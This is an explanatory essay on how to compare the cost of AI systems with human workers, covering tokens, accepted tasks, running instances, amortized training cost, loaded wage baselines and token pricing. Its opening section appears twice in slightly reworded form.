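# Choosing the right unit when comparing AI systems to human workers

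## The four units and the questions they answer

Economists, employers and AI researchers compare AI systems with human workers to learn what each costs, how much work each can do, and when one might replace the other. The comparison is difficult because the two kinds of work are measured differently. Employers buy a person's time by the hour or the year, but they buy most AI work by the token, a fragment of text about three quarters of an English word long. A token is neither an hour of work nor a finished piece of it. Anyone comparing the two has to choose a unit first, and the choice can change the answer greatly. Published estimates of how many human workers one company's AI systems are equivalent to range from about 100,000 to 80 million.

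The four units in common use are tokens, finished tasks, running copies of a model, and the price of the work plus a share of what it cost to make the model.

### Tokens, training and inference

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about four characters of English, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. OpenAI counts the tokens a customer sends (input) separately from the tokens the model generates (output), and the two can have different prices. Some models also generate reasoning tokens before they answer. The customer never sees these, but OpenAI bills them as output, so a short reply can cost as much as a long one.

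Developers train a model by running it over huge quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the trained model to do work. Both take computing power, or compute, which engineers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or, for a whole company, in the number of Nvidia H100 data-centre chips that would supply the same amount. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses the chip measure and covers research, training and inference at the largest AI developers. It puts OpenAI's total for September 2025 at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, with around 44% of it used for inference. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a paper on trading AI output like a commodity, gives a higher inference share of over 60% across the major providers in early 2025. But it credits that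 figure to a source it dates to 2023, before the period the figure describes, so the OpenAI estimate is safer to use.

A trained model is a set of files that its owner can load onto many machines to run many copies at once. Each running copy is an instance. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use "agent" in nearly the same sense, for one continuously running session of a model. Chips that train a model can later run it. The essay *counting agis* quotes Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as expecting the machines used for one training run to support millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

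### Fixed, marginal and average cost

Suppose a publisher spends $20,000 on editing and typesetting a book and $4 on printing each copy. The $20,000 is a fixed cost, which stays the same however many copies the publisher sells. The $4 is the marginal cost, the cost of one more. Average cost spreads the fixed part over everything sold:

average cost = fixed cost ÷ quantity + marginal cost

At 1,000 copies the average is $24. At 20,000 copies it is $5. The marginal cost is $4 in both cases.

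AI models have the same cost structure, with training as the one-time fixed cost and inference as the marginal cost that recurs with every request. The marginal cost is different for the buyer and the seller. For each additional task, a firm that buys AI work pays for the tokens and any staff time the task takes up, while the company that sells the tokens pays for chip time and electricity. The price of the tokens is usually higher than the seller's marginal cost because the seller also has to recover the cost of training, research and staff.

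Anthropic's accounts give an idea of the gap. The company took in $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported from its filing to go public in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so revenue was about 1.7 times the compute bill. The research firm Sacra points out that the bill covers more than serving customers, so the ratio does not give a profit margin on each token. But because serving customers cannot have cost more than the whole bill, buyers on average paid at least 1.7 times what the computing for their requests cost. The company still made an operating loss that quarter. Its prices covered the cost of running the models but not all its other costs, so a token price is a poor guide both to what the work costs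 to produce and to what the seller must eventually charge.

### The four units

AI companies bill by the token. A price per million tokens is public, exact and easy to compare between sellers. But it leaves out how many tokens a task takes, which varies widely between models, and OpenAI itself warns customers that a lower price per million tokens does not necessarily mean a lower bill.

The finished task is a piece of work that the buyer accepts. The cost per accepted task is everything spent to get one acceptable result, including failed attempts, checking and repair. Dividing it by what a person would cost for the same task gives the cost ratio. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-2 set of abstract puzzles, considers cost per task the most direct way to compare the efficiency of people and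 AI systems. The paper's own system cost $38.99 for each puzzle it tried on the official test, but it got 72.9% of them right, so each solved puzzle cost about $53. On a public set, the same system cost about half as much per puzzle tried, $19.69. The paper attributes most of the difference to an unreliable connection to the underlying model. Even on the cheaper run, 84% of the calls to the model failed, and retries added to the cost.

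An instance is one running copy of a model. People who count instances usually want to convert them into human-equivalent workers, each being the amount of AI activity that does what one full-time person would do on the same tasks. The simplest conversion uses hours. A copy that runs day and night works 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so one copy supplies the hours of about 4.2 employees. Li and Bye make a conversion of this kind and note that it counts only working time. Copies work much faster than people, and the quality of their work varies, so hours alone are a poor measure of how much gets done.

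Amortized training cost is the one-off cost of making a model, spread over all the work the model does in its lifetime. Adding it to the marginal cost gives the average cost, as with the publisher's $5 book. It is hard to estimate when a model goes on sale because nobody knows how many tokens the model will generate before a better one replaces it.

### The three questions

People who compare AI with human workers mostly want to know whether an employer will hand a task to the AI, how much the economy's output will change, or how fast AI research will speed up. They often quote the same numbers for all three questions.

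An employer deciding about a task needs the buyer's cost per accepted task and the cost of a person doing the same task. Past spending on training is irrelevant to that decision, except in so far as the seller has built it into the price. The employer also needs to know what a success is worth. *UpBench* (2025), a test of AI agents on real labour-market tasks, compares AI alone, AI with human help, and a person alone by the net value to expect from each. In the simplest version of that calculation, where a failure is worth nothing, the expected net value is

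p × V − c

where p is the chance of success, V the value of a successful result and c the cost of the attempt. Say that AI alone succeeds half the time for $2, and a person succeeds nine times in ten for $42. The two options break even when the result is worth $100. Below that the cheap, unreliable option wins, and above it the person does. *UpBench* finds the same order on its own data, with AI alone best for low-value tasks, AI with human help in the middle, and people alone for work of very high value or risk. A failure that does damage, such as a payment to the wrong account, pushes the break-even point down.

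So a low AI price does not settle the employer's decision, and some evidence suggests that price matters less than one would think. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) looked at business customers who pay for Claude by the token. Tasks typical of computing and mathematical occupations cost over 50% more than sales tasks but dominated use, and across all tasks the more expensive ones tended to see more use. Anthropic concludes that cost plays an immaterial role in which tasks firms automate. I would be cautious about the word "immaterial" because usage records include only the tasks that firms went ahead with and omit any they priced and turned down.

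## The four units and the questions they answer

Economists, employers and AI researchers compare AI systems with human workers to learn what each costs, how much work each can do, and when one might substitute for the other. The comparison is difficult because the two kinds of work are measured differently. An employer pays for a person's time by the hour or the year, but for most AI work by the token, a fragment of text about three quarters of an English word long. A token is neither an hour of work nor a finished piece of it, so any comparison requires choosing a unit first. That choice can change the answer greatly. For example, published estimates of how many human workers one company's AI systems are equivalent to range from about 100,000 to 80 million.

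The four common units are tokens, finished tasks, running copies of a model, and the price of the work plus a share of what it cost to make the model.

### Tokens, training and inference

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about four characters of English, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. OpenAI counts the tokens a customer sends (input) separately from the tokens the model generates (output), and the two can have different prices. It also bills, as output, for reasoning tokens, which some models generate while working out an answer and which the customer never sees, so a two-line reply can cost as much as a long essay.

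Developers train a model by running it over huge quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the trained model to do work. Both take computing power, or compute, which engineers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or, for a whole company, in the number of Nvidia H100 data-centre chips that would supply the same amount. The research group Epoch AI uses the chip measure in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, which covers research, training and inference at the largest AI developers. It put OpenAI's total for September 2025 at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, with around 44% of it used for inference. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a paper on trading AI output like a commodity, gives a higher share for inference, over 60% across the major providers in early 2025. But it credits that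 figure to a source it dates to 2023, so the OpenAI estimate is safer to rely on.

A trained model is stored as a set of files. Its owner can load those files onto many machines and run many copies at once. Each running copy is an instance. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses "agent" in nearly the same sense, for one continuously running session of a model. Chips that train a model can later run it. The essay *counting agis* quotes Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. He expects the machines used for one training run to support millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

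### Fixed, marginal and average cost

Suppose a publisher spends $20,000 on editing and typesetting a book and $4 on printing each copy. The $20,000 is a fixed cost, which stays the same however many copies the publisher sells. The $4 is the marginal cost, the cost of one more. Average cost spreads the fixed part over everything sold:

average cost = fixed cost ÷ quantity + marginal cost

At 1,000 copies the average is $24. At 20,000 copies it is $5. The marginal cost is $4 in both cases.

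AI models have the same cost structure, with training as the one-time fixed cost and inference as the marginal cost of each request. The marginal cost is different for the buyer and the seller. For each additional task, a firm that buys AI work pays for the tokens and any staff time the task takes, while the company that sells the tokens pays for chip time and electricity. The seller usually charges more than that because it also has to recover the cost of training, research and staff.

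Anthropic's accounts give an idea of the gap between what buyers pay for tokens and what the computing costs. The company took in $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from its filing to go public. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The research firm Sacra points out that this spending covers more than serving customers, so dividing revenue by it does not give a profit margin on each token. But serving customers cannot have cost more than the whole compute bill, so buyers on average paid at least 1.7 times what the computing for their requests cost. Anthropic still made an operating loss that quarter because its revenue did not also cover all its other costs.

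### The four units

Sellers bill for AI use by the token. The price per million tokens is public, exact and easy to compare between sellers. But it leaves out how many tokens a piece of work takes, which varies from model to model. OpenAI itself warns customers that a lower price per million tokens may not mean a lower total bill.

The finished task is a piece of work that the buyer accepts. The cost per accepted task is everything the buyer spends to get one, including failed attempts, checking and repair. Dividing it by what a person would cost for the same task gives the cost ratio. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-2 abstract puzzles, considers cost per task the most direct way to compare the efficiency of people and AI systems. The paper's own system cost $38.99 for each puzzle it tried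 on the official test and solved 72.9% of the puzzles, so each solved puzzle cost about $53. On a public set of puzzles, the same system cost about half as much per attempt, $19.69. The paper says the difference was probably due to an unreliable connection to the underlying model, which led to retried calls that added to the cost.

An instance is one running copy of a model, and people who count instances usually want to convert them into human-equivalent workers. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI activity that does what one full-time person would do on the same tasks. The simplest conversion uses hours. A copy that runs day and night works 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so one copy supplies the hours of about 4.2 employees. Li and Bye make this kind of conversion and note that it counts only working time. Copies can work much faster than people, and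 the quality of their work varies, so hours alone are a rough guide to how much gets done.

Amortized training cost is the one-off cost of making a model, divided by all the work the model does in its life. Adding it to the marginal cost gives an average cost, like the publisher's $5 book. Amortized cost is uncertain because nobody knows, when a model goes on sale, how many tokens it will generate before a better model replaces it.

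### The three questions

People who compare AI with human workers mostly want to know whether an employer will hand a task to the AI, how much the economy's output will change, or how fast AI research will speed up. They often quote the same numbers for all three questions.

An employer deciding about a task needs the buyer's cost per accepted task and the cost of a person doing the same task. Past spending on training is irrelevant to that decision, except in so far as the seller has built it into the price. The employer also needs to know what a success is worth. *UpBench* (2025), a test of AI agents on real labour-market tasks, compares AI alone, AI with human help, and a person alone by the net value to expect from each. In the simplest version of that calculation, where a failure is worth nothing, the expected net value is

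p × V − c

where p is the chance of success, V the value of a successful result and c the cost of the attempt. Say that AI alone succeeds half the time for $2, and a person succeeds nine times in ten for $42. The two options break even when the result is worth $100. Below that the cheap, unreliable option wins, and above it the person does. *UpBench* arrives at the same order, with AI alone best for low-value tasks, AI with human help in the middle, and people alone for work of very high value or risk.

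Some evidence suggests that the AI's price matters less to employers than one would expect. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) looked at customers who pay for Claude by the token. Tasks typical of computing and mathematical occupations cost over 50% more than sales tasks but dominated use, and more expensive tasks tended to be used more overall. Anthropic concludes that cost plays an "immaterial" role in what firms automate. That is a strong conclusion to draw from usage records, which include only the tasks that firms went ahead with and not those they priced and turned down.

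Handing a task to AI also falls far short of replacing an employee. A job is a bundle of tasks, and *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) values each task in an occupation by the annual wage and the share of working time the task takes. If AI takes over a task that fills 30% of the week, the employer has freed 30% of that person's time, and can cut a post only by reshuffling work among several people. (The paper estimates time shares from ratings of each task's importance, which are only a rough substitute for measured time.) Workers already commonly delegate single tasks to AI. One in five US workers say that AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor, according to a survey summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. But in November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from its own office,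 and none met the standard it set for an employee.

Questions about the economy's output require quantities as well as costs. A task that AI does at a tenth of the human cost adds little to national output if few people ever did it, or if there are too few chips to do it at scale. For this reason, *GATE* (2025), a model of an economy in which AI gradually takes over tasks, separates two uses of compute. Training compute widens the range of tasks that AI can do and can make existing ones cheaper to run. Inference compute runs the AI on those tasks, and extra inference can improve the results, for instance by generating many answers and picking the best. Forecasting output therefore requires the stock of inference compute, the amount used per human-equivalent hour of work, and the share of tasks that AI can do. The forecast should also account for training, because the chips, power and engineers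 used for it could have produced something else.

The price of a token matters little for the speed of AI research. When a laboratory that controls its own chips runs an AI researcher, it mainly gives up experiments it could have run on the same hardware. The speed of research depends more on the number of instances, how fast each one works, and how well their efforts combine. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, has a leading company running about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute. Together, those copies would do the raw thinking of 50 million people. Few forecasters would treat that as 50 million researchers, since many workers on one problem achieve less than their number suggests, a loss known as the parallelization penalty. In a July 2026 report, which Epoch AI also summarises, Phil Trammell argues that the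 difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work could cap progress even with millions of automated researchers. How quickly progress accelerates once AI does much of the research is called takeoff speed.

### An invented job

The table applies each unit to the same job to show how the choice of unit affects the answer. The job and all the figures are invented.

| Assumption (invented) | Figure |
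|---|---|
| Tasks each month | 1,000 |
| Time a person takes per task | 1 hour |
| Cost of that hour | $60 |
| Tokens per AI attempt | 500,000 |
| Price of tokens | $5 per million |
| Share of AI attempts that the employer accepts | 60% |
| Human time to check each attempt | 15 minutes |

If people did all the work, it would take 1,000 hours a month, or about six full-time staff, and cost $60,000. One AI attempt costs $2.50 in tokens, so trying each of the month's 1,000 tasks once costs $2,500. The employer accepts 600 of the results and rejects 400. Someone has to check all 1,000 to sort them, which takes 250 hours and costs $15,000 if the checker is also paid $60 an hour. The cost of an accepted task then depends on whether the employer runs the 400 failures through the AI again or gives them to a person.

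Most of these figures are close to published ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), agents running on two different models cost $0.94 and $2.39 a task on average, excluding the cost of checking their work, while human workers charged $24.79. The single price of $5 is a simplification, since input and output tokens rarely cost the same. The acceptance rate and the checking time are the least certain assumptions, because both vary greatly with the kind of work.

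Epoch AI estimated in a September 2026 report that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the $2.50 attempt would cost about 19 cents a year later, but the 15 minutes spent checking it would still cost $15.

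## What an hour of human work costs

The invented job assumes that an hour of a person's time costs $60. That rate determines the cost of having people do the tasks, and most of the cost of using AI, because people check the AI's work. Many comparisons calculate the hourly cost from a salary, which is only part of what an employer pays.

### From the wage to the productive hour

The latest US figures, for June 2026, are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Private employers spent an average of $46.89 per hour worked, with $32.82 going to wages and $14.07 to benefits such as paid leave, insurance and legally required contributions. For full-time staff the total was $54.00, including $36.97 in wages, so each dollar of wages came with another 46 cents in benefits. The markup was 25 cents for part-time workers and 63 cents in state and local government,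 so no single multiplier converts wages to total cost for every employer. Multipliers also go out of date because benefits and wages rise at different rates. Private employers' benefit costs rose 3.9% in the year to September 2026 and wages 3.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026).

The Bureau divides by hours actually worked, so the $54.00 already includes $4.40 for paid leave. Subtracting holidays from the working year as well would count them twice. The figure does not include overhead, meaning the desk, the software licences, the manager and the personnel department. Adding overhead gives the loaded labour cost. The $60 in the invented job fits an average full-time employee with $6 an hour of overhead. The $6 is a guess, and a real employer should take the number from its own accounts.

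Nobody spends every working hour on the tasks that an AI might take over. Meetings, email and waiting for other people use up some of the day, and the employer pays for that time too:

cost per productive hour = loaded cost per hour worked ÷ share of working time spent on the tasks

If staff spend three quarters of their time on the tasks, a productive hour costs $80.

| What the price includes | One-hour task | 1,000 tasks a month |
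|---|---|---|
| Average full-time wage | $36.97 | $36,970 |
| Wage and benefits | $54.00 | $54,000 |
| Wage, benefits and overhead (overhead invented) | $60.00 | $60,000 |
| The same, per productive hour (share of time invented) | $80.00 | $80,000 |

The comparison should use the same hourly rate for the person who checks the AI's work as for the person the AI might replace. The 15-minute check costs $9.24 at the bare wage and $20 at the productive rate, so a higher human rate also makes the AI option more expensive.

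The right row depends on which costs would change. A firm that hands a few tasks to an AI system saves no rent, and it saves wages only if it cuts hours or finds the person other useful work. If it closes a whole department, or decides not to open one, it also avoids the cost of overhead and meetings, so $80 is the better figure for that decision.

### Whose hour it is

Pay varies far more than the markups do. In March 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024), an hour of work by someone on the median wage cost employers $34.91. For workers at the 10th percentile the cost was $17.64, and for those at the 90th it was $88.96. The mean was $46.13, about a third above the median, so it overstates what a typical worker costs.

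A high hourly rate can still mean a low cost per task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) compares outside contractors with the maintainers of a code repository at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve the same handful of real problems from that repository. On one bug the maintainer needed 5 minutes and the contractor 81, and both fixes earned full marks. At $60 an hour, the maintainer's fix would cost $5 and the contractor's $81. The maintainer would have to charge more than $970 an hour for the contractor, still at $60, to be cheaper.

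The AI models did about as well on these problems as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. The sample is tiny, but the gap is large enough that an AI much cheaper than a newcomer may be no cheaper than a colleague who knows the system. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours.

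In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein said that METR wants to time people who would naturally do such tasks, since timing a random passer-by would reveal little. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that timing only capable people hides how rare the ability is. Someone who can solve a simple differential equation may do it as quickly as most people multiply two two-digit numbers. Rein agreed that the measure deliberately leaves expertise out. That may suit a measure of AI capability, but anyone pricing the work has to account for expertise in the hourly rate, or an hour from a tax lawyer will cost the same as an hour from a clerk.

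### Three published baselines

Kwa and colleagues timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens. METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. METR uses these lengths to calculate an AI's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

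This method gives hours but no price, so anyone using it to compare costs has to choose an hourly rate. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors wrote that METR had spent over $150,000 on timing people. The paper reports 2,529 hours of attempts, which suggests a rate of about $60 an hour if the two totals cover the same work.

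Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked instead of timing. Their benchmark, which OpenAI built, consists of work from 44 occupations, such as legal, nursing and engineering tasks. The experts who wrote the tasks had 14 years' experience on average and reported how long each one took in real life. Other experts from the occupation reviewed the times, and OpenAI multiplied them by the median wage for the occupation. Across 220 tasks the average was 404 minutes and $361, or about $54 an hour. (The paper's summary statistics for the same tasks give 9.49 hours and $398, about $42 an hour.)

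Those prices cover only wages. Adding the average markup for full-time workers' benefits raises $361 to about $527. The paper also acknowledges that median wages probably understate the cost of such experienced people.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used market prices in *Remote Labor Index*. They collected 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, and recorded what the freelancer earned or, failing that, the freelancer's estimate of a fair price for redoing the work. Projects averaged $633 and 28.9 hours, or about $22 an hour, and the median price was $200. Market prices have the advantage of already covering the freelancer's insurance, equipment and idle time.

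The price of a freelance project leaves out the client's time for writing the brief, choosing a freelancer and checking the result. The prices are also self-reported and may run high. The 358 freelancers the project recruited had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork over 2,341 hours, or only about $10 an hour. Perhaps the projects they offered paid better than their usual work.

| Baseline | Where the hours come from | Where the price comes from | Rate per hour | Main omissions |
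|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Timed successful attempts | The user chooses | None given | Failed attempts |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Experts' reports, which others review | Median wage for the occupation | About $54 | Benefits, overhead, review of human work |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Freelancers' reports | Earnings or a fair price | About $22 | Client's time, failed projects |

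A ten-hour project would cost about $540 at the expert's rate and $220 at the freelancer's. An AI that did it for $300, including the cost of checking its work, would be cheaper than the expert but more expensive than the freelancer.

### Estimates, failures and checking

Even METR estimated some of its human task times. In the original study, researchers supplied their own estimates for 21 of 169 tasks. METR later expanded the set to 228 tasks, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of these use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Where METR did time people, it typically had about four attempts per task.

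Measuring how long people take gets harder as tasks get longer. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less. At $60 an hour, timing four people on a single month-long task of 167 hours would cost about $40,000. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR added much longer tasks with estimated human times in November 2026.

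*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes the cheaper method of predicting human times from how well AI models do on the tasks. This makes a cost comparison circular, since the AI's own performance would help set the human price. The method may also work poorly on short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so AI results are little help in estimating how long a task in that range takes a person.

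On METR's longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR used only the successes to estimate how long each task takes. Kwa and colleagues excluded the failures because their payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to an easier task, so many failures revealed little about how hard the work was. But they acknowledge that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially the long ones, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the AI models' time horizons rose by 28–47%. Another bias makes METR's tasks look longer, because contractors who do not know a project work more slowly than its regular staff.

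The other baselines favour people more obviously. Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects that a reasonable client would have accepted, so the human success rate is 100% by construction. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the baseline. An employer who wanted that result would have to pay for all the attempts.

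Patwardhan and colleagues include expert review in the cost of AI work but not in the cost of human work, though they say that reviewing human work is common. The review of AI work took an average of 109 minutes and cost $86. If a supervisor's review of a colleague's work took as long and cost the same, the cost of the human work would rise from $361 to $447.

Human work therefore also has a cost per accepted task. Suppose a supervisor in the invented job spends six minutes on each human result and sends back one in twenty for a complete redo. At $80 per productive hour, an accepted task costs ($80 + $8) ÷ 0.95, or $92.63, two and a half times the bare wage.

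### Schooling, hiring and onboarding

People have training costs too. One training run serves every copy of a model, but every new employee needs their own schooling, recruitment and onboarding.

Employers usually pay for schooling indirectly, through the wage, because people who spent years qualifying can usually ask for more. Buyers of tokens similarly pay for a model's training through the price. Adding the cost of a degree to the wage would count the employer's share twice. The wage repays only part of the cost, however, since governments and families bear much of it. An estimate of what the whole economy spends on an hour of skilled work should include the part that wages do not repay. The money for current workers' schooling has already been spent, so only the schooling of future workers is still a choice.

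Employers do pay for hiring and onboarding. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the experts who applied to write tasks for *GDPval*, and put them through an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The $361 doesn't include the cost of any of this. Kwa and colleagues treat new staff as starting to be useful after about a month, but cite a range from a few weeks to more than a year.

Suppose a new employee produces nothing for the first month, or 167 hours. At $60 an hour, the employer spends $10,020 on that month. This adds about $5 to each hour if spread over the next 2,000 hours of work, roughly a year, and $1.67 if spread over 6,000 hours. Onboarding the six people in the invented job would cost $60,120, and the employer would pay another $10,020 to onboard each replacement.

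Benchmarks usually miss the cost of preparing a worker for a task because they start timing when the task begins. *TasteVal* paid each of its experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, which at $60 an hour would be $240 to $960 a person. AI systems need background too. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the task instructions to 42% of their original length, OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Someone has to write those instructions, but every copy of the model can use the same set.

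### A checklist for a human baseline

Published baselines often omit the basics. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks that test AI with images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state the number of participants and any important difference between the human and AI tests, and to justify the absence of a baseline if they have none. A cost comparison needs more than that:

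1. Describe the comparison person by occupation, experience and familiarity with the project, and explain why an employer would give that person the task.
2. State how many people attempted each task, and mark every time as measured, self-reported or estimated.
3. Give people and the AI the same instructions, tools and time limit, or list the differences.
4. Judge human work by the standard that the AI has to meet, and count the hours people spent on failed attempts.
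5. Say whether the price is a wage, a loaded cost or a market rate, and give its year and country.
6. Charge for checking on both sides, at the same hourly rate.
7. Show hiring and onboarding as a separate item, with the length of stay it assumes, and leave schooling out of an employer's comparison.
8. Repeat the calculation for a second plausible person, such as a contractor in place of an experienced employee, and report both results if the cheaper option changes.

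## Comparing by token

Most cost comparisons start with tokens because, unlike an hour of a person's time, they have published prices. AI companies publish several prices for each model, for different kinds of tokens, so the bill depends on how many of each kind the work uses.

### What the bill counts

OpenAI multiplies the number of tokens in each category by that category's rate and adds up the results. For the leading models, output tokens cost about five times as much as input tokens, and they include hidden reasoning tokens. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on an archive of scanned financial records, reasoning tokens made up a third of the output from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 71% from Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

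Agents also use a lot of cached input. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the software that runs an agent sends the whole history again at every step. If an agent takes 20 steps and each one adds 2,400 tokens, the first call sends 2,400 tokens, the second 4,800 and the last 48,000. The total is 504,000 tokens, of which only 48,000 are new. Sellers store text they have already processed and charge much less to reuse it, but storing it can cost extra. In its September 2026 rate card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic charged $10 per million ordinary input tokens, $12.50 per million to store tokens for five minutes and $0.25 per million to read them back.

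As a result, most of an agent's tokens account for a small share of its cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down coding agents' token use and spending at the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. With the model set to reason briefly, cached input made up 90% of the tokens and 27% of the cost. Output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost.

The table applies that mix to the 500,000 tokens of one attempt in the invented job, which gives about 33,000 tokens of fresh input, 449,000 of cached input and 18,000 of output. Prices are per million tokens and come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page and, for GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's general price list. OpenAI has since released successors to both of its models.

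| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | One attempt, with caching | One attempt, without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $1.07 | $4.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $1.68 | $5.72 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $0.34 | $1.14 |

Without caching, the attempt costs three to four times as much with the same model and number of tokens. The figures leave out the charge for storing text, which would add about eight cents to the GPT-6 Astra attempt. Speed changes the price too. Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs Claude Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster, and it charged half price for batch processing of Mythos 5.1, where customers submit work in bulk and wait for the results. The invented job's $2.50 per attempt falls near the middle of the range in the table.

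### Why tokens from different models are not equal

Each developer divides text into tokens by its own rules, so the same page can have different token counts. Models differ more in how many tokens they use on the same work. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon had identical list prices for input, cached input and output, but an attempt cost $0.62 with Sol and $2.45 with Argon. Argon produced almost six times as much output, but most of the gap came from uncached input. Argon used about 911,000 uncached input tokens per attempt, which cost $1.82, while Sol read nearly all its input from the cache.

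Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much per token as Argon for both input and output, but it cost less per attempt, at $1.56. A buyer who chose between the two by list price would have picked Argon, which cost more per attempt. The cost per attempt includes all attempts, whether or not the answer was right.

The models with the lowest token prices do tend to be cheap per task. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) ran data-analysis agents on models whose input prices ranged from $0.06 to $10 per million tokens. An average task cost $0.055 with GLM, a low-priced Chinese model, and $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times as much. The true gap may be wider, because GLM's usage records do not show cached input and the paper charged all input at the full rate. A hundredfold difference in list price is a fair guide to which model will cost less, but a twofold or threefold difference is too small to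 rely on.

### The invented job, priced in tokens

One attempt in the invented job costs $2.50 in tokens, and a person doing the same task costs $60:

cost ratio = $2.50 ÷ $60 = 0.042, or about 4%

At that ratio the AI looks 24 times cheaper than the person, but the calculation includes only the tokens for a single attempt. It leaves out failed attempts and checking, which cost far more in this job.

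Even the narrow figure is uncertain. The model and caching choices in the table above put the ratio anywhere from 0.6% to 9.5%. The ratio also depends on the person chosen, since $2.50 is 11% of the $22 an hour that freelancers charged in the *Remote Labor Index*. *ACEM* (2026), a paper on estimating the cost of AI software work, reports that the same model can use up to 30 times as many tokens on one run of a task as on another, and that the runs that use more do not reliably succeed more often. If the $2.50 run were the cheapest in a set with that spread, the most expensive would use 15 million tokens and cost $75, more than the person.

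### How fast the price is falling

Epoch AI's estimate that AI gets 13 times cheaper each year refers to the cost of reaching a given score on a test. The price of a token is only one part of that cost. The estimate uses five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that Epoch AI calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over about three years. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter. That leaves 53% after one quarter, and after four

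0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 = 0.079, or about one thirteenth.

On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% in January 2025 for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

The decline in cost slows over time. Right after AI first reaches a level of performance, the cost of that level falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. An employer whose task has been within AI's reach for two years should therefore expect much smaller savings than the 13-fold average.

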